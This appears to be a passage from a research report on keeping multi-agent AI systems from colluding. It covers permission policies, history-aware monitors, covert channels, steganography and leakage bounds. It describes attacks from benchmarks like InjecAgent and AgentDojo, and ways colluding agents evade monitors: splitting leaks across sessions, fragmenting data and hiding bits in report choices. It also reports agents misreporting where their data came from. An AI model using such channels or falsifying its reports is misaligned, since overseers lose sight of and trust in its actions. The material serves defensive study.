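|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Cashier | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Manager | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Clerk | | | ✓ | | | ✓ |

Buyer and Cashier have all six permissions between them, but an obvious shortcut misses this pair. The shortcut is to start with the agent that has the most permissions and keep adding whichever agent fills the most gaps. That means starting with Manager, which lacks permission to add suppliers and to send payments. No other agent has both permissions, so the shortcut ends with a group of three, and anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the policy holds.

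With four agents there are only six pairs to check, but Li and colleagues show that the problem is hard in general by translating set cover puzzles into permission policies. They turn each item into a permission and each subset into a user with the corresponding permissions, and set k = B + 1. The resulting policy fails only if B subsets cover every item. A fast method for every permission check would therefore solve every set cover puzzle quickly. Since set cover is NP-complete, they conclude that checking the policy is coNP-complete.

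This result carries over to delegation protocols. The proof uses only a list of who holds which permissions, so it doesn't matter whether those permissions can change or how agents pass them on. An attenuating protocol also produces such a list.

For a company with 1,000 agents and a task that must take at least six of them, checking every group of five means checking

1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 / 120 ≈ 8.25 trillion groups.

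At a million groups a second, this would take about three months. Checking every group of ten at the same speed would take more than eight billion years.

If the group size stays fixed, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. N agents form fewer than N⁵/120 groups of five, so doubling the number of agents multiplies the work by about 32. For pairs, it multiplies the work by about four. The group size is the exponent, so the problem becomes intractable when the group size can grow with the number of agents. Li and colleagues note that the running time of a straightforward algorithm grows exponentially only in k. If the policy is just that no single agent may hold everything, the company can check the agents one at a time.

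The company can often search far fewer groups, because two agents with the same permissions for a task are interchangeable and the search needs only one of them. A task with eight permissions allows at most 255 non-empty combinations. However many agents the company has, that leaves at most about 8.6 billion groups of five, which would take under three hours to check at the same speed. Many companies run large numbers of identical agents, so the actual number of groups could be far lower.

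The company could instead make the policy stricter and easier to check. If no agent may hold more than two of the six permissions in the table, two agents can hold at most four, so the task takes at least three agents. The company can check this by counting each agent's permissions. But the limit would also rule out Manager's permissions, even though Manager can't complete the task with any one other agent.

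Many companies instead declare certain roles mutually exclusive. Checking that nobody has two conflicting roles is quick, because it involves one user at a time. But Li and colleagues prove that checking whether the exclusions guarantee the policy is coNP-complete too, even when each exclusion involves just two roles and the policy only forbids any one user from holding all the permissions it covers. The company doesn't have to repeat this second check whenever it appoints an agent, only when the policy, the exclusions or the permissions attached to roles change. Li and colleagues also show how to turn the check into a logic problem that existing solvers often handle well.

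All these checks are based on who holds which permissions at one moment, but an agent's permissions can change partway through a task. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, Bob places an order, loses the permission to place orders and then gains the permission to authorise payments. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can authorise payment for his own order unless the system keeps a record of who placed it.

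## Stopping forbidden combinations of permitted actions

A system that records who placed each order can stop Bob from authorising payment for his own order. A similar system could stop Reader and Sender from leaking a customer's details by combining a permitted lookup with a permitted email. Its designers must decide how much history to keep and whose actions to include.

### Why checks on single actions don't add up

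Without such a record, a verifier that accepts the lookup and the email separately also accepts one followed by the other. It can prevent the combination only by always refusing one of the two. A more intelligent verifier would face the same choice if it considered only one action at a time.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, call a forbidden combination of permitted actions a compositional authorization failure. Their definition starts from a local rule, which accepts or refuses each action in the current state, and a global policy Φ, which states what the user authorised for the task as a whole. A trace is the sequence of actions in one run. A compositional authorization failure is either

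- a single trace that violates Φ although the local rule accepts every action in it, or
- a finite set of traces that jointly violate Φ although the local rule accepts every action in each of them.

The leak by Reader and Sender is a single-trace failure if the trace includes both agents' actions. Pandey and colleagues have one agent in mind, but their definition works equally well for a group.

A monitor that keeps track of an agent's earlier actions can catch violations that build up within a single trace. Pandey and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but the user had consented to only a limited total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made no measurable difference (20 of 60). A guard that added up what the agent had already disclosed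 prevented every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the total even without a guard, so the frequency of these failures depends on the model.

### Violations that no single run contains

Failures that involve several traces are harder to picture. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user is busy with an ordinary meeting, and the assistant proposes slot 10. In another run with the same availability, the user is busy with a confidential interview, and the assistant proposes slot 11. Either proposal is fine by itself. But if the runs differed only in the reason the user was busy, the proposal depended on that reason, and someone who knew the assistant's habits could infer the interview from the proposed slot.

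The rule it breaks compares two traces, t and t′:

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, hi is the sensitive context the agent can read, and D selects the part of that context the agent may use for the declared purpose. The agent's disclosure is obs, and α keeps the features of it that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offers. If two runs have the same low and the same authorised part of hi, their disclosures must therefore match in those features.

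Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one trace at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule. A trace always agrees with itself, so every trace complies when taken alone, and flagging any of them would be a false alarm.

The proof depends on requiring that the monitor raise no false alarms. A monitor could stop the leak by blocking every proposal once the assistant has read a reason, but it would also block harmless ones. To avoid those false alarms, someone has to compare runs, either while the agent works or in a later audit. Judging by their published designs, none of the six agent guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. The company can also prevent the leak without having to detect it, by having the assistant write proposals from a copy of the calendar that leaves out the reasons.

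Comparing runs doesn't settle every case, because a language model may choose slot 11 at random, and a finite number of runs gives only statistical evidence that the reason made a difference. Pandey and colleagues also tested nine language models as judges on the scheduling example. When judging one action at a time, eight never blocked it, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked it in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 1 of 30 for a harmless control. The judges couldn't have identified the violation this way because they lacked the other run. When they received both runs, eight flagged the pair in all 30 trials, but Llama-4-Maverick did so in only 17, even though it had the necessary information.

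The argument also applies to colluders who split a leak between two runs. Suppose the company forbids any set of runs that includes both a lookup of a record and an email containing it. A run with only the lookup or only the email complies, so a monitor that judges each run separately and raises no false alarms must let both through.

### The Chinese Wall

Access rules based on a user's past access long predate AI agents. Brewer and Nash presented the Chinese Wall policy in 1989 to manage conflicts of interest, particularly in finance. Under this policy, a new consultant may read any company's files. Once she has read Bank A's, she may not read another bank's, but she may still read an oil company's.

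The policy groups files into company datasets, and the datasets of competing companies into conflict classes. *The Chinese Wall Policy*, a University of Texas lecture, gives two rules:

- Reading: someone may read a file if it belongs to a company whose files they have already read, or to a conflict class in which they have read nothing.
- Writing: someone may write to a company's files only if the reading rule gives them access and they have no access to unsanitized information about any other company.

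The writing rule prevents a form of collusion. Suppose Ann has read the files of Bank A and an oil company, while Ben has read those of Bank B and the same oil company. Both have followed the reading rule. If Ann could copy Bank A's figures into the oil company's files, Ben could read them there and have inside information on two competing banks. The writing rule stops her because she has access to Bank A's files.

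A drawback of this protection is that people can lose write access implicitly, as *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024), a re-examination of the model, notes. Ann can write to Bank A's files until she reads the oil company's, after which she can't write to either.

If the company applied the Chinese Wall policy to its agents, then after its first lookup Reader could write only to the customer records. This would stop the relay, because Reader couldn't pass the text to Sender. But Reader also couldn't send the orchestrator the reports that make Reader useful, unless someone sanitized them first.

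Conflict classes are also too rigid for some conflicts, an objection that *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* attributes to Lin (1989). For example, two readers may each have a conflict of interest with an author but not with each other. A conflict class can't represent this case because all its members conflict with one another, but a list of forbidden pairs can.

### Composition closure

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a list of forbidden pairs to the permissions that agents pass on. The pairs consist of types of action, such as reading a confidential document and sending an external message, and Muruaga calls the constraint composition closure. Software outside the language model records every action in a session, which begins when a person starts a task. Each agent's scope is

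S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of action types that may not both occur in the session. When an agent delegates, the software combines its scope with the limits of the new agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The permissions can only shrink, as under the attenuation rule. A sub-agent inherits the list of forbidden pairs and can't remove any of them. New pairs can be added because each one restricts the agent further.

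If the company puts "read a customer record" and "email an outsider" on the list as a pair, the verifier will refuse Sender's email once Reader has looked up a record in the same session, even if Sender hasn't read anything itself.

Muruaga's composition soundness theorem covers forbidden outcomes that each require at least one particular pair of action types. If X contains such a pair for every forbidden outcome, no sequence of accepted actions can produce any of these outcomes. Any sequence that did would include actions of both types in some pair in X, and the verifier would have refused the later action because the earlier one was already in the record.

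The theorem has three assumptions:

- The list is complete. It must include a required pair for every outcome the company wants to prevent.
- The verifier admits actions one at a time. If it checked Reader's lookup and Sender's email simultaneously, neither would be in the record yet, and both would pass.
- The list stays fixed during the session. The declared purpose of a task can exempt certain pairs, but only before the session starts.

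Forbidding a pair of actions also blocks harmless combinations of them. An email sent in the morning rules out looking up a record in the afternoon, even though the email can't have contained that record. A lookup for a billing complaint also stops Sender from answering the customer who complained. The company could exempt billing tasks, but then the rule wouldn't prevent leaks during those tasks.

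Muruaga's software can also forbid ordered sequences of two or more actions. An agent barred from reading a document and then sending it outside might copy the text into another file and send it through an internal channel. Every pair of these steps may be acceptable, so the company has to forbid the whole sequence of reading, writing and sending internally.

### What complete and incomplete lists achieved

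Muruaga tested the rules on InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents that use tools. In the data-stealing attacks, the agent obtains private data and then sends it to the attacker. Attacks that do direct harm may need only one action.

| Rules in force | Data-stealing attacks that succeeded (of 544) | Direct-harm attacks that succeeded (of 510) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Complete list | 0% | 60.4% |
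| List with one pair removed | 39.9% | 82.0% |

This test used no live model. InjecAgent supplied the earlier steps, and Muruaga's software decided whether to block the attacker's tool. Muruaga wrote the list for this benchmark, so the 0% mainly confirms that the software implements the theorem. The more informative result is that removing just one of the list's eight pairs let through 39.9% of the data-stealing attacks.

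The other tests also exposed gaps in the rules. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into each run to simulate a fully compromised model. All the attempts to send data or money to the attacker failed, but 18 of the 609 attacks succeeded, four of them because the list of forbidden combinations lacked the pair "read" and "delete". In Agent Security Bench, the test software had classified two kinds of data-export tool as tools for writing, so the ban on reading and then sending data outside didn't apply to them, and 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through.

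The protection also made agents less useful. Muruaga had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt AgentDojo's legitimate tasks in 949 combinations of task and attack. The share it completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. These figures cover all six of the system's checks, including one that compares each action with the declared purpose, so the effect of the forbidden pairs alone is unknown. The software decided quickly, with 99% of decisions taking 0.24 milliseconds or less on an idle computer.

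### Splitting the work across sessions

Muruaga also tested the system against 24 attack variants designed with full knowledge of it. The system blocked 23. The one it did not block read the data in one session and sent it in another.

Reader and Sender could do the same. On Monday, Reader looks up a customer record and passes the text to Sender, which keeps it in memory. On Tuesday, a new session starts with an empty action record, and Sender emails the text to an outsider. The lookup and the email happen in different sessions, so neither session contains the forbidden pair, and the soundness theorem still holds for both.

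Muruaga's threat model excludes this attack by assuming the adversary can't operate across sessions. It also assumes that only one agent is compromised at a time, but the theorem still holds within each session when several are, because the proof doesn't depend on which agent performs which action. Muruaga says the remaining problem is coordination across sessions, and leaves the tracking it would require to future work.

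One remedy is to keep a single permanent log for all sessions, but the rule must then take account of which record Reader looked up and what Sender's email contains. If the rule simply banned pairs of action types, Reader's first lookup would prevent Sender from ever emailing an outsider again.

### Reviewing fragments together

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule of this kind. Its system, FlowReview, tries to identify which protected item an action would use, such as a customer record or an access code. It then checks whether the policy allows that use, and a separate gate blocks the action if the policy doesn't.

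Identification can fail when agents divide an item among themselves. In one of their examples, one agent supplies the digits 12, another supplies 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. Neither message contains the code. If R is the procedure that identifies a protected item, ⊥ means that it finds none, and a₁, …, aₘ are the fragments, then

R({aᵢ}) = ⊥ for every i, while R({a₁, …, aₘ}) = z.

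Zhang and colleagues built fragments with this property and had a reviewer examine them either separately or together. They replayed the same proposed actions each time, under a policy that denied the use and under one that allowed it.

| What the reviewer examined | Denied uses that went ahead | Authorised uses that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each fragment separately | 413 of 480 | 459 of 480 |
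| All fragments together | 0 of 480 | 459 of 480 |

In one recorded case, three agents held six, five and five of the 16 fields in an incident record. A fourth agent proposed sending the record to a support address. Separate review let the record be sent even when the policy prohibited it, but joint review allowed it only when the policy did.

The 413 failures occurred partly because FlowReview is designed to let an action proceed if the reviewer can't identify the protected item. Blocking all such actions would have stopped the leaks that occurred under separate review, but also the authorised uses. Joint review avoided this trade-off because the reviewer could identify the item.

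Because Zhang and colleagues constructed the fragments, the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would assemble forbidden information in ordinary work. In a more natural test, models wrote their own messages around fragments they had received. Another model then assembled and used the denied item in 3 of 60 cases, all with Gemma3-27B. The gate with joint review blocked all three. But the authorised use succeeded in only 15 of 60 cases, so the models may often have failed to combine the fragments.

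Agents can also defeat joint review by dividing the information more finely. When 15 of 16 agents each held part of a record, in 19 of 168 runs the reviewer couldn't establish that the parts belonged together, although every field was present, so those proposals escaped the block. Changes of format also caused problems. Converting disguised text to a standard form reduced the number of denied uses in 22 of 40 comparisons but increased it in 8, because each way of recognising the text missed some forms that the other caught.

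Joint review also depends on a reliable account of where each fragment came from. When agents kept that account themselves, they misreported the permission attached to an outside claim, or how far to trust it, in 676 of 840 runs, even when given explicit instructions for recording origins. Zhang and colleagues then had ordinary software record which messages each result drew on, and had a separate model apply the policy. With each of four models in that role, no denied action went ahead in 480 runs. Honest mistakes alone make the agents' own accounts unreliable, and colluding agents would also have a reason to falsify them.

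### Screening pairs before deployment

Both systems need someone to decide in advance which combinations or uses to forbid. The collusion test in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* can help identify candidates. It draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write to a resource that the other reads, or if the two can message each other. Messaging always counts as a link in both directions, since even an agent that only takes instructions sends back results that could influence whoever instructed it.

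A link also has to meet a threshold, θ, which the company chooses. The test measures the distance between two permissions as

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources (0 for the whole company) and F is a weight from 1 to 2 for how sensitive they are. Suppose customer records and outside email belong to different top-level departments, and the records have a weight of 1.75. Their distance is then 1.75 × ½ = 0.875. The paper's worked example uses a threshold of about 0.22. For two agents that can message each other, the test uses the greatest distance between any permission of one and any permission of the other.

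Influence can pass along any chain of links, and an agent's reach includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence. The test flags two agents, U and V, if at least one of these holds:

- Authorization composition: U can approve access that V uses, and U can influence V.
- Decision manipulation: U can approve access that V uses, and V can influence U. For example, Payer might write the summary that an approving agent relies on.
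- Cross-domain exposure: U can influence V, and their reaches include two areas that the company wants to keep apart, one in U's reach and the other in V's.

Reader and Sender don't approve anything for each other, so the clauses about approval don't apply. But both exchange messages with the orchestrator, which gives Reader a path of influence to Sender. If the company declares that customer data and outside email must stay apart, the cross-domain clause correctly flags the pair, since together they have enough permissions to leak a record.

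The same clause can flag many harmless pairs. Suppose the company has 20 agents: the orchestrator, Reader, Sender and 17 others that work in other departments and can neither read customer records nor email outsiders. All 19 appointees exchange messages with the orchestrator, so every agent can influence every other, and each one's reach includes everything any of them may do. The clause therefore flags all 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs of appointees. Only one of those pairs, Reader and Sender, holds both permissions needed for the leak.

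Raising the threshold enough to remove the other 170 flags would also remove the useful one, because it would cut the path between Reader and Sender. The orchestrator may read customer records, so its distance from each of the 17 other agents is at least 0.875. If nothing in the company has a higher weight than those records, the orchestrator's distance from Reader and from Sender is exactly 0.875, so any threshold high enough to remove the harmless links would remove these two as well.

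The paper calls the cross-domain clause intentionally conservative, treats a flag as a reason for review, and leaves measuring the screening's precision to future work. In a company where every agent reports to one orchestrator, a reviewer learns little from the clause. A narrower version could count only the permissions that U and V hold themselves, while still allowing influence to pass through other agents. It would flag one of the 171 pairs, and the company could then add "read a customer record" and "email an outsider" to its list of forbidden combinations.

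### What the verifier must know about a coalition

Muruaga's proof works for any group of actions that share one record, whichever agents perform them, so binding a coalition requires a record that covers every session in which its members act and every service they use. The verifier must also update this record before each action goes ahead, as with the shared ledger for budgets. This is feasible inside one company that routes all tool calls through a single gateway. It is much harder if Reader works for the company and Sender works for a supplier with its own verifier, because the two verifiers would have to share their records.

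The rule list must cover every route to a forbidden outcome, including routes that several agents complete together. It doesn't have to name the agents, so it needn't grow when the company appoints more. The verifier only compares the next action with what has already happened, so it doesn't need the search for dangerous groups that made separation of duty so hard to check in advance. But a new tool can open a route that the list doesn't cover, so the company has to review the list whenever it adds a tool.

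Some rules also require the verifier to know which identities belong to the same party. The company needs both purchasing and payment, so it can't forbid them from occurring in the same record. It can only require that different parties place an order and pay for it. If Bob controls two agents under unrelated names, he can use one for each step, and the verifier will count two parties unless it can link both agents to him.

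Even with correctly linked identities, the rule fails if Buyer and Cashier belong to different owners who have agreed to split the proceeds of a false order. To stop that, the company needs a rule about the order itself, such as requiring proof of delivery from someone outside the agreement.

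## Communication between agents that cannot be fully closed

A rule that tracks where a customer's details go works only if somebody can see them move. Reader might hide the details in something that looks harmless, such as the order of the items in a report. To prevent this, the company would have to solve the confinement problem for Reader, which means blocking hidden routes as well as open ones.

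### The customer, the service and the bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data that the service's owner must not learn. A service that does its job badly produces wrong results as evidence, but one that leaks data generally leaves no evidence.

Access controls can keep the service away from files it doesn't need, but not from the customer's data, which it needs to do its work. Lampson lists several ways the service could then pass the data to its owner. It could save the data in a file the owner can open, or send the owner a message. It could open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same file. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can detect the changes in the machine's speed.

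The bill is also on the list, because the owner must receive a copy and the service can choose an amount that encodes part of the data. Lampson estimates that a suitably restricted form of bill still leaks "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For example, if any whole-dollar amount from $100 to $163 looks plausible, the service can choose among 64 amounts and so send log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

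Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for things nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the computer. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel and shared files as storage. Later writers use the term for any unintended way of passing information, including a message hidden in a bill and the board that OpenAI's agents improvised in July 2026.

Total isolation would confine the service, but Lampson calls it impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposes masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into a channel. The customer can calculate the bill from a published price list, and the service can accept or refuse the job, as a supplier can with a purchase order. The operating system would have to keep the service's load on the computer to a pattern the customer specified, perhaps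 by slowing the service down.

Masking can take a lot of resources, and it may still let a little information leak. If the service can look at the data before it decides whether to refuse a job, the refusal can give the owner one bit. Lampson mentions that customers who can accept some leakage could use fewer resources by limiting the channel's capacity, the amount of information it can carry. He also doubted that there was a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own list contained all the kinds he had been able to think of.

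### Why useful output leaves room

An agent usually has more choice in what it writes in a report than in a bill. If it can pick any of M acceptable outputs, its choice can convey log₂ M bits to someone who knows how to read it.

Suppose Reader ends each report by recommending one of four follow-up steps, and all four are usually defensible. Each recommendation can then carry two bits. A nine-digit account number takes about 30 bits, so Reader could convey one in 15 reports while making only sensible recommendations.

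The company can prescribe the layout and wording of the reports, but not the recommendation, because that is what it wanted Reader for. Some tasks, such as adding up a column of figures, have a single right answer that others can check, so Reader can't send a message through its choice of answer. Even then, Reader could send one by varying how long it takes. Lampson points out that a program can send information reliably through any nonzero effect on the computer's performance, however small, although the rate may be very low.

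### The prisoners' problem

If the company can't remove every channel, it might hope to detect when its agents use one. Gustavus Simmons posed this problem in 1983 as a story about two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. The warden, Ward, reads all their letters and will put them in solitary confinement if he finds any sign of a code. Encryption would hide their plan but show Ward that they had a secret, so they need steganography, which hides the existence of a secret message.

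Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, turned the story into a theorem. Their Ward knows how likely every ordinary letter is, given the letters before it. He also knows the method Alice would use, and he may even choose the secret text that she would hide. He lacks only her key. His advantage is

|Pr[Ward raises the alarm when there is a hidden message] − Pr[Ward raises the alarm when there is none]|

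An advantage of zero means that he might as well guess. By the theorem, Alice and Bob can keep the advantage negligible against any warden with a realistic amount of computing time, under four assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe in them, and much of modern cryptography needs them, but nobody has proved that they exist.
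- Ordinary letters contain enough randomness. The measure is min-entropy, −log₂ of the probability of the most likely letter, and it must not stay at zero. If Alice always had to send the same letter, she could hide nothing in it.
- Alice can produce ordinary letters herself.
- Alice and Bob share a secret key.

Later work weakened two of these assumptions. Von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography* gave protocols for parties who have never met or exchanged a secret, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016) presented an unconditionally secure protocol, contrary to Hopper and colleagues' argument that secure steganography requires one-way functions. Messages could therefore stay hidden from Ward even if one-way functions don't exist.

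Language models write varied text, so agents that use them can easily meet the requirement for randomness. Whether they can meet the other requirements is an empirical question. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites early evidence that they can hide simple messages and are getting better at it.

The theorem applies to a warden who, like Ward, sees only the letters, so it doesn't cover a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It means that the company can't treat a clean transcript as proof that its agents exchanged nothing else, though it doesn't show that any particular pair of agents is hiding messages.

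### Removing what nobody can detect

Ward can destroy a hidden message without detecting it. If he replaces each of Alice's letters with one he writes himself, neither her hidden message nor her open one can reach Bob. Hopper and colleagues recount that postal censors in the Second World War sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random to destroy any messages hidden in them.

A useful filter has to preserve the open content, and this limits what it can remove. Hopper and colleagues model the limit as a rule about which replacements are acceptable for which letters. Let δ be the highest probability, over all possible replacement letters, that a replacement would be acceptable for Alice's next letter. If δ = 1, some replacement is always acceptable, and Ward can close the channel by sending it every time. If δ always stays below some number less than 1, Alice and Bob can still communicate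 secretly. The theorem for this case assumes that everyone, including Ward, can generate ordinary letters by the same procedure. In general, the most they can then count on is about

log₂(1/δ) bits per letter.

Suppose a filter rewrites each of Reader's reports in its own words but keeps the recommendation. If the four follow-up steps are equally likely, any rewritten report has a one-in-four chance of matching the recommendation in Reader's next report, so δ = ¼ and two bits remain. The filter removes whatever Reader hid in the wording, but not the choice of recommendation that makes the report useful. Schroeder de Witt cites a similar argument that paraphrasing doesn't affect messages hidden in a text's meaning, and tests in which simple paraphrasing made the text noticeably less useful.

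As Hopper and colleagues describe it, the US Department of Defense's guide to covert channels recommends limiting the bandwidth of channels that are too expensive to eliminate and auditing them for signs of use. Hopper and colleagues' theorem undermines the audit, which relies on detection, but not the limit on bandwidth.

### Protocols that give colluders nothing to choose

A protocol can also remove hidden messages by removing the choices that would carry them. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) did this for card games played over a network without a dealer. Two poker players who secretly share information about their hands have a large, illegal advantage. Earlier protocols treated the cheats as a single adversary and ensured that it learned nothing beyond what the cheats' own cards revealed. Lepinski and colleagues wanted to stop the cheats from coordinating.

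A protocol is collusion-free if cheating players can achieve nothing with it that they couldn't achieve in an ideal game, where each player sits in a sealed room and can communicate only with an honest dealer.

Secure protocols need random numbers, and players can hide messages in those numbers. The solution is for the players to generate all the randomness before anyone has a card, so that any hidden messages at this stage can contain only what the cheaters could have told each other before the game. During play, once a player has chosen a move, the protocol accepts only one message for it, and the other players can check that message without seeing the player's cards. A cheater can still signal through the choice of move, for instance by raising a bet, but players in the sealed rooms could do that too.

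This protocol requires the players to exchange sealed physical envelopes at the end of the first phase, which give each player a secret that no accomplice can know. Lepinski and colleagues prove that for some games, public messages alone would not be enough. Two cheats could agree in advance on the same random numbers and each run a copy of the same cheating program. Both copies would receive every public message, so each cheat would always know what the other was doing.

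The proof also requires that the game be finite and that all moves be public. The second condition fails in a variant of poker where players exchange some of their cards and the others see only how many. No collusion-free protocol exists for that variant, although ordinary poker has one. The cryptography relies on trapdoor permutations, functions that are infeasible to reverse without a secret shortcut. The players must also have no other way to communicate during the game. Lepinski and colleagues acknowledge that cheats could still signal by winking, coughing or timing their messages, and that closing those channels won't be easy.

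Cryptographers later replaced the envelopes with a mediator that relays the players' messages. The protocol is collusion-free if the mediator is honest, and the usual security guarantees still hold if it is not. In this model, they have found collusion-free protocols for any function that several parties want to compute together.

A company that routes its agents' messages through one gateway could use that gateway as the mediator. Such a protocol could run a sealed-bid auction or a vote, where the agents choose from a short list of moves. It would help much less with Reader's reports, because Reader sends reports even in the ideal version of that job. The protocol therefore lets the reports convey anything they could convey in the sealed rooms.

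### One bit about a loan applicant

So the company falls back on limiting capacity. Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on leaked bits may not limit the harm. He adapts Lampson's story so that the service and the owner can reason about each other, and calls them strategic agents.

Suppose the company is a lender. For each loan application, Reader chooses between two approved acknowledgements, and Sender emails the chosen one to the broker who referred the applicant. The broker has an agent of its own, which colludes with Reader. If an applicant's record contains 10,000 bits, the choice of wording can reveal at most one ten-thousandth of it. The argument then runs as follows:

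1. The company can check that an acknowledgement looks reasonable but not that Reader chose it for the right reason. One bit per application therefore remains.
2. Reader and the broker's agent both know how lending works. Each can conclude that the most valuable fact in the record is whether the applicant is likely to default.
3. They don't need to spend any capacity on agreeing which fact to send, because their shared knowledge has settled that.
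4. The one remaining bit can therefore carry the answer.

Say that one applicant in ten is likely to default. The broker earns $1,000 by selling an overpriced rescue loan to such a person but loses $200 each time it approaches anyone else. If it approached everyone, it would lose an average of $80 per applicant (0.1 × $1,000 − 0.9 × $200), so without the bit it approaches no one and does no harm. With the bit, it approaches only the likely defaulters and makes an average of $100 per applicant.

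The same limit works well for other secrets. If the record also contains a random six-digit access code, one bit raises the chance of guessing it from one in a million to two in a million. The limit protects the code because only the whole code is useful, and sending it would take about 20 bits, or about 20 acknowledgements. The company therefore also has to limit how many acknowledgements Reader can write about the same person.

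Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, so it has no reason to pick out the most damaging fact.
- The two parties lack the shared knowledge or other means they would need to settle on a damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them, meaning the average number of bits it takes to report that fact.

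A conventional program written for one task often meets the first condition. That condition is hard to establish for a language model, because nobody can tell from its weights what it would send. The second condition looks doubtful for agents trained on much of the same text, and it fails if the two agents agreed on a fact in advance.

That leaves the third, which is more demanding than it sounds. When one applicant in ten is likely to default, the entropy of the answer is

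−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits per applicant.

A rarer fact calls for a tighter limit, such as 0.08 bits for a medical diagnosis that affects one person in a hundred. Keeping the average capacity below the limit doesn't protect everyone. If the company let Reader choose the wording for only 200 of every 1,000 applications, the average capacity would fall to 0.2 bits per applicant, well below the 0.47-bit limit, but Reader could still expose those 200 people.

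### Objections to the argument

Schroeder de Witt considers the objection that the colluders are just compressing data with a codebook they already share. He accepts this description but says the important point is that they choose which information to keep according to the damage it will do.

He also concedes that the basic observation is not new. Researchers in quantitative information flow, who measure leaks mathematically, already judge a leak by what it is worth to an attacker. They take that value as given, whereas strategic agents may find a damaging use that the analyst hadn't considered. The note is an informal argument with no new theorem. A lender that already knows which facts are dangerous can do the calculation with existing methods. The warning is most useful to a company that has a limit in bits and assumes that limit is safe.

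An overseer could also use better AI to find secret channels. Schroeder de Witt replies that the overseer would mostly get better at monitoring and at reducing capacity, while the agents would get better at using whatever capacity remained. He adds that an overseer can't test for a secret channel by posing as the broker's agent if the real agents can authenticate each other. His reply holds for detecting channels but is less convincing for removing them. A more capable overseer could take over more of the choices that carry hidden messages, and Hopper and colleagues' Ward can replace a letter without understanding it.

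Schroeder de Witt also claims that capacity can't be reduced to zero while the output stays useful. This is too strong as a general rule, since Lampson's customer can write the bill and still get the service. Similarly, the lender could have ordinary software choose the wording of each acknowledgement. But if the broker needs to know whether the lender approved the loan, it will learn something about the applicant from the decision itself, however it is worded.

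### Certifying how much can leak

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) proposes a system that removes choices from how agents compose messages and tracks the choices that remain. An agent first fills in a restricted summary with fixed fields, and a fixed rule turns the summary into a message. If several messages would be acceptable, the system can use public random numbers to select one instead of letting the agent choose. The agent attaches a cryptographic proof, or an attestation from secure hardware, that it followed the procedure. A verifier checks the proof, the format and the link to earlier messages, and rejects any message that fails.

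Let S be the secret that colluders want to convey, T the messages that the verifier accepts, A the information the task permits and R the public random numbers. I(S; T | A, R) is then the number of bits that T reveals about S to someone who already knows A and R. Tailor proves that

I(S; T | A, R) ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ | Cₜ) + Σ Lₜ

Here Zₜ is the restricted summary behind message t, and Cₜ is everything in A and R together with the earlier messages. Lₜ is an allowance for channels the verifier doesn't fully close, such as timing, tool calls and actions in the outside world. Because Cₜ includes the earlier messages, the bound also holds for colluders who adapt to those messages.

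The proof assumes that every message passes the verifier, that the verifier and the attached proofs work correctly, and that each allowance is at least as large as the real leak. The last assumption is the hardest to justify. If the company allows 0.1 bits for timing and Reader can send two, the inequality understates how much can leak. Tailor calls the allowances obligations and recommends that operators declare them. The proof does not cover physical side channels or attacks on the verifier.

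The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that leakage is small. Tailor also gives a lower bound on leakage, since an agent free to choose among M valid meanings can convey about log₂ M bits. If Reader chooses among its four follow-up steps, the system must count two bits of leakage per report. If the step is picked using public random numbers, the system can count none, but the company loses the use of Reader's judgement.

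The bound also does not count anything the company places in A, the information that the task permits in messages. If the company includes the customer's record in A, Reader can pass on the full text and the certified leakage will still be zero.

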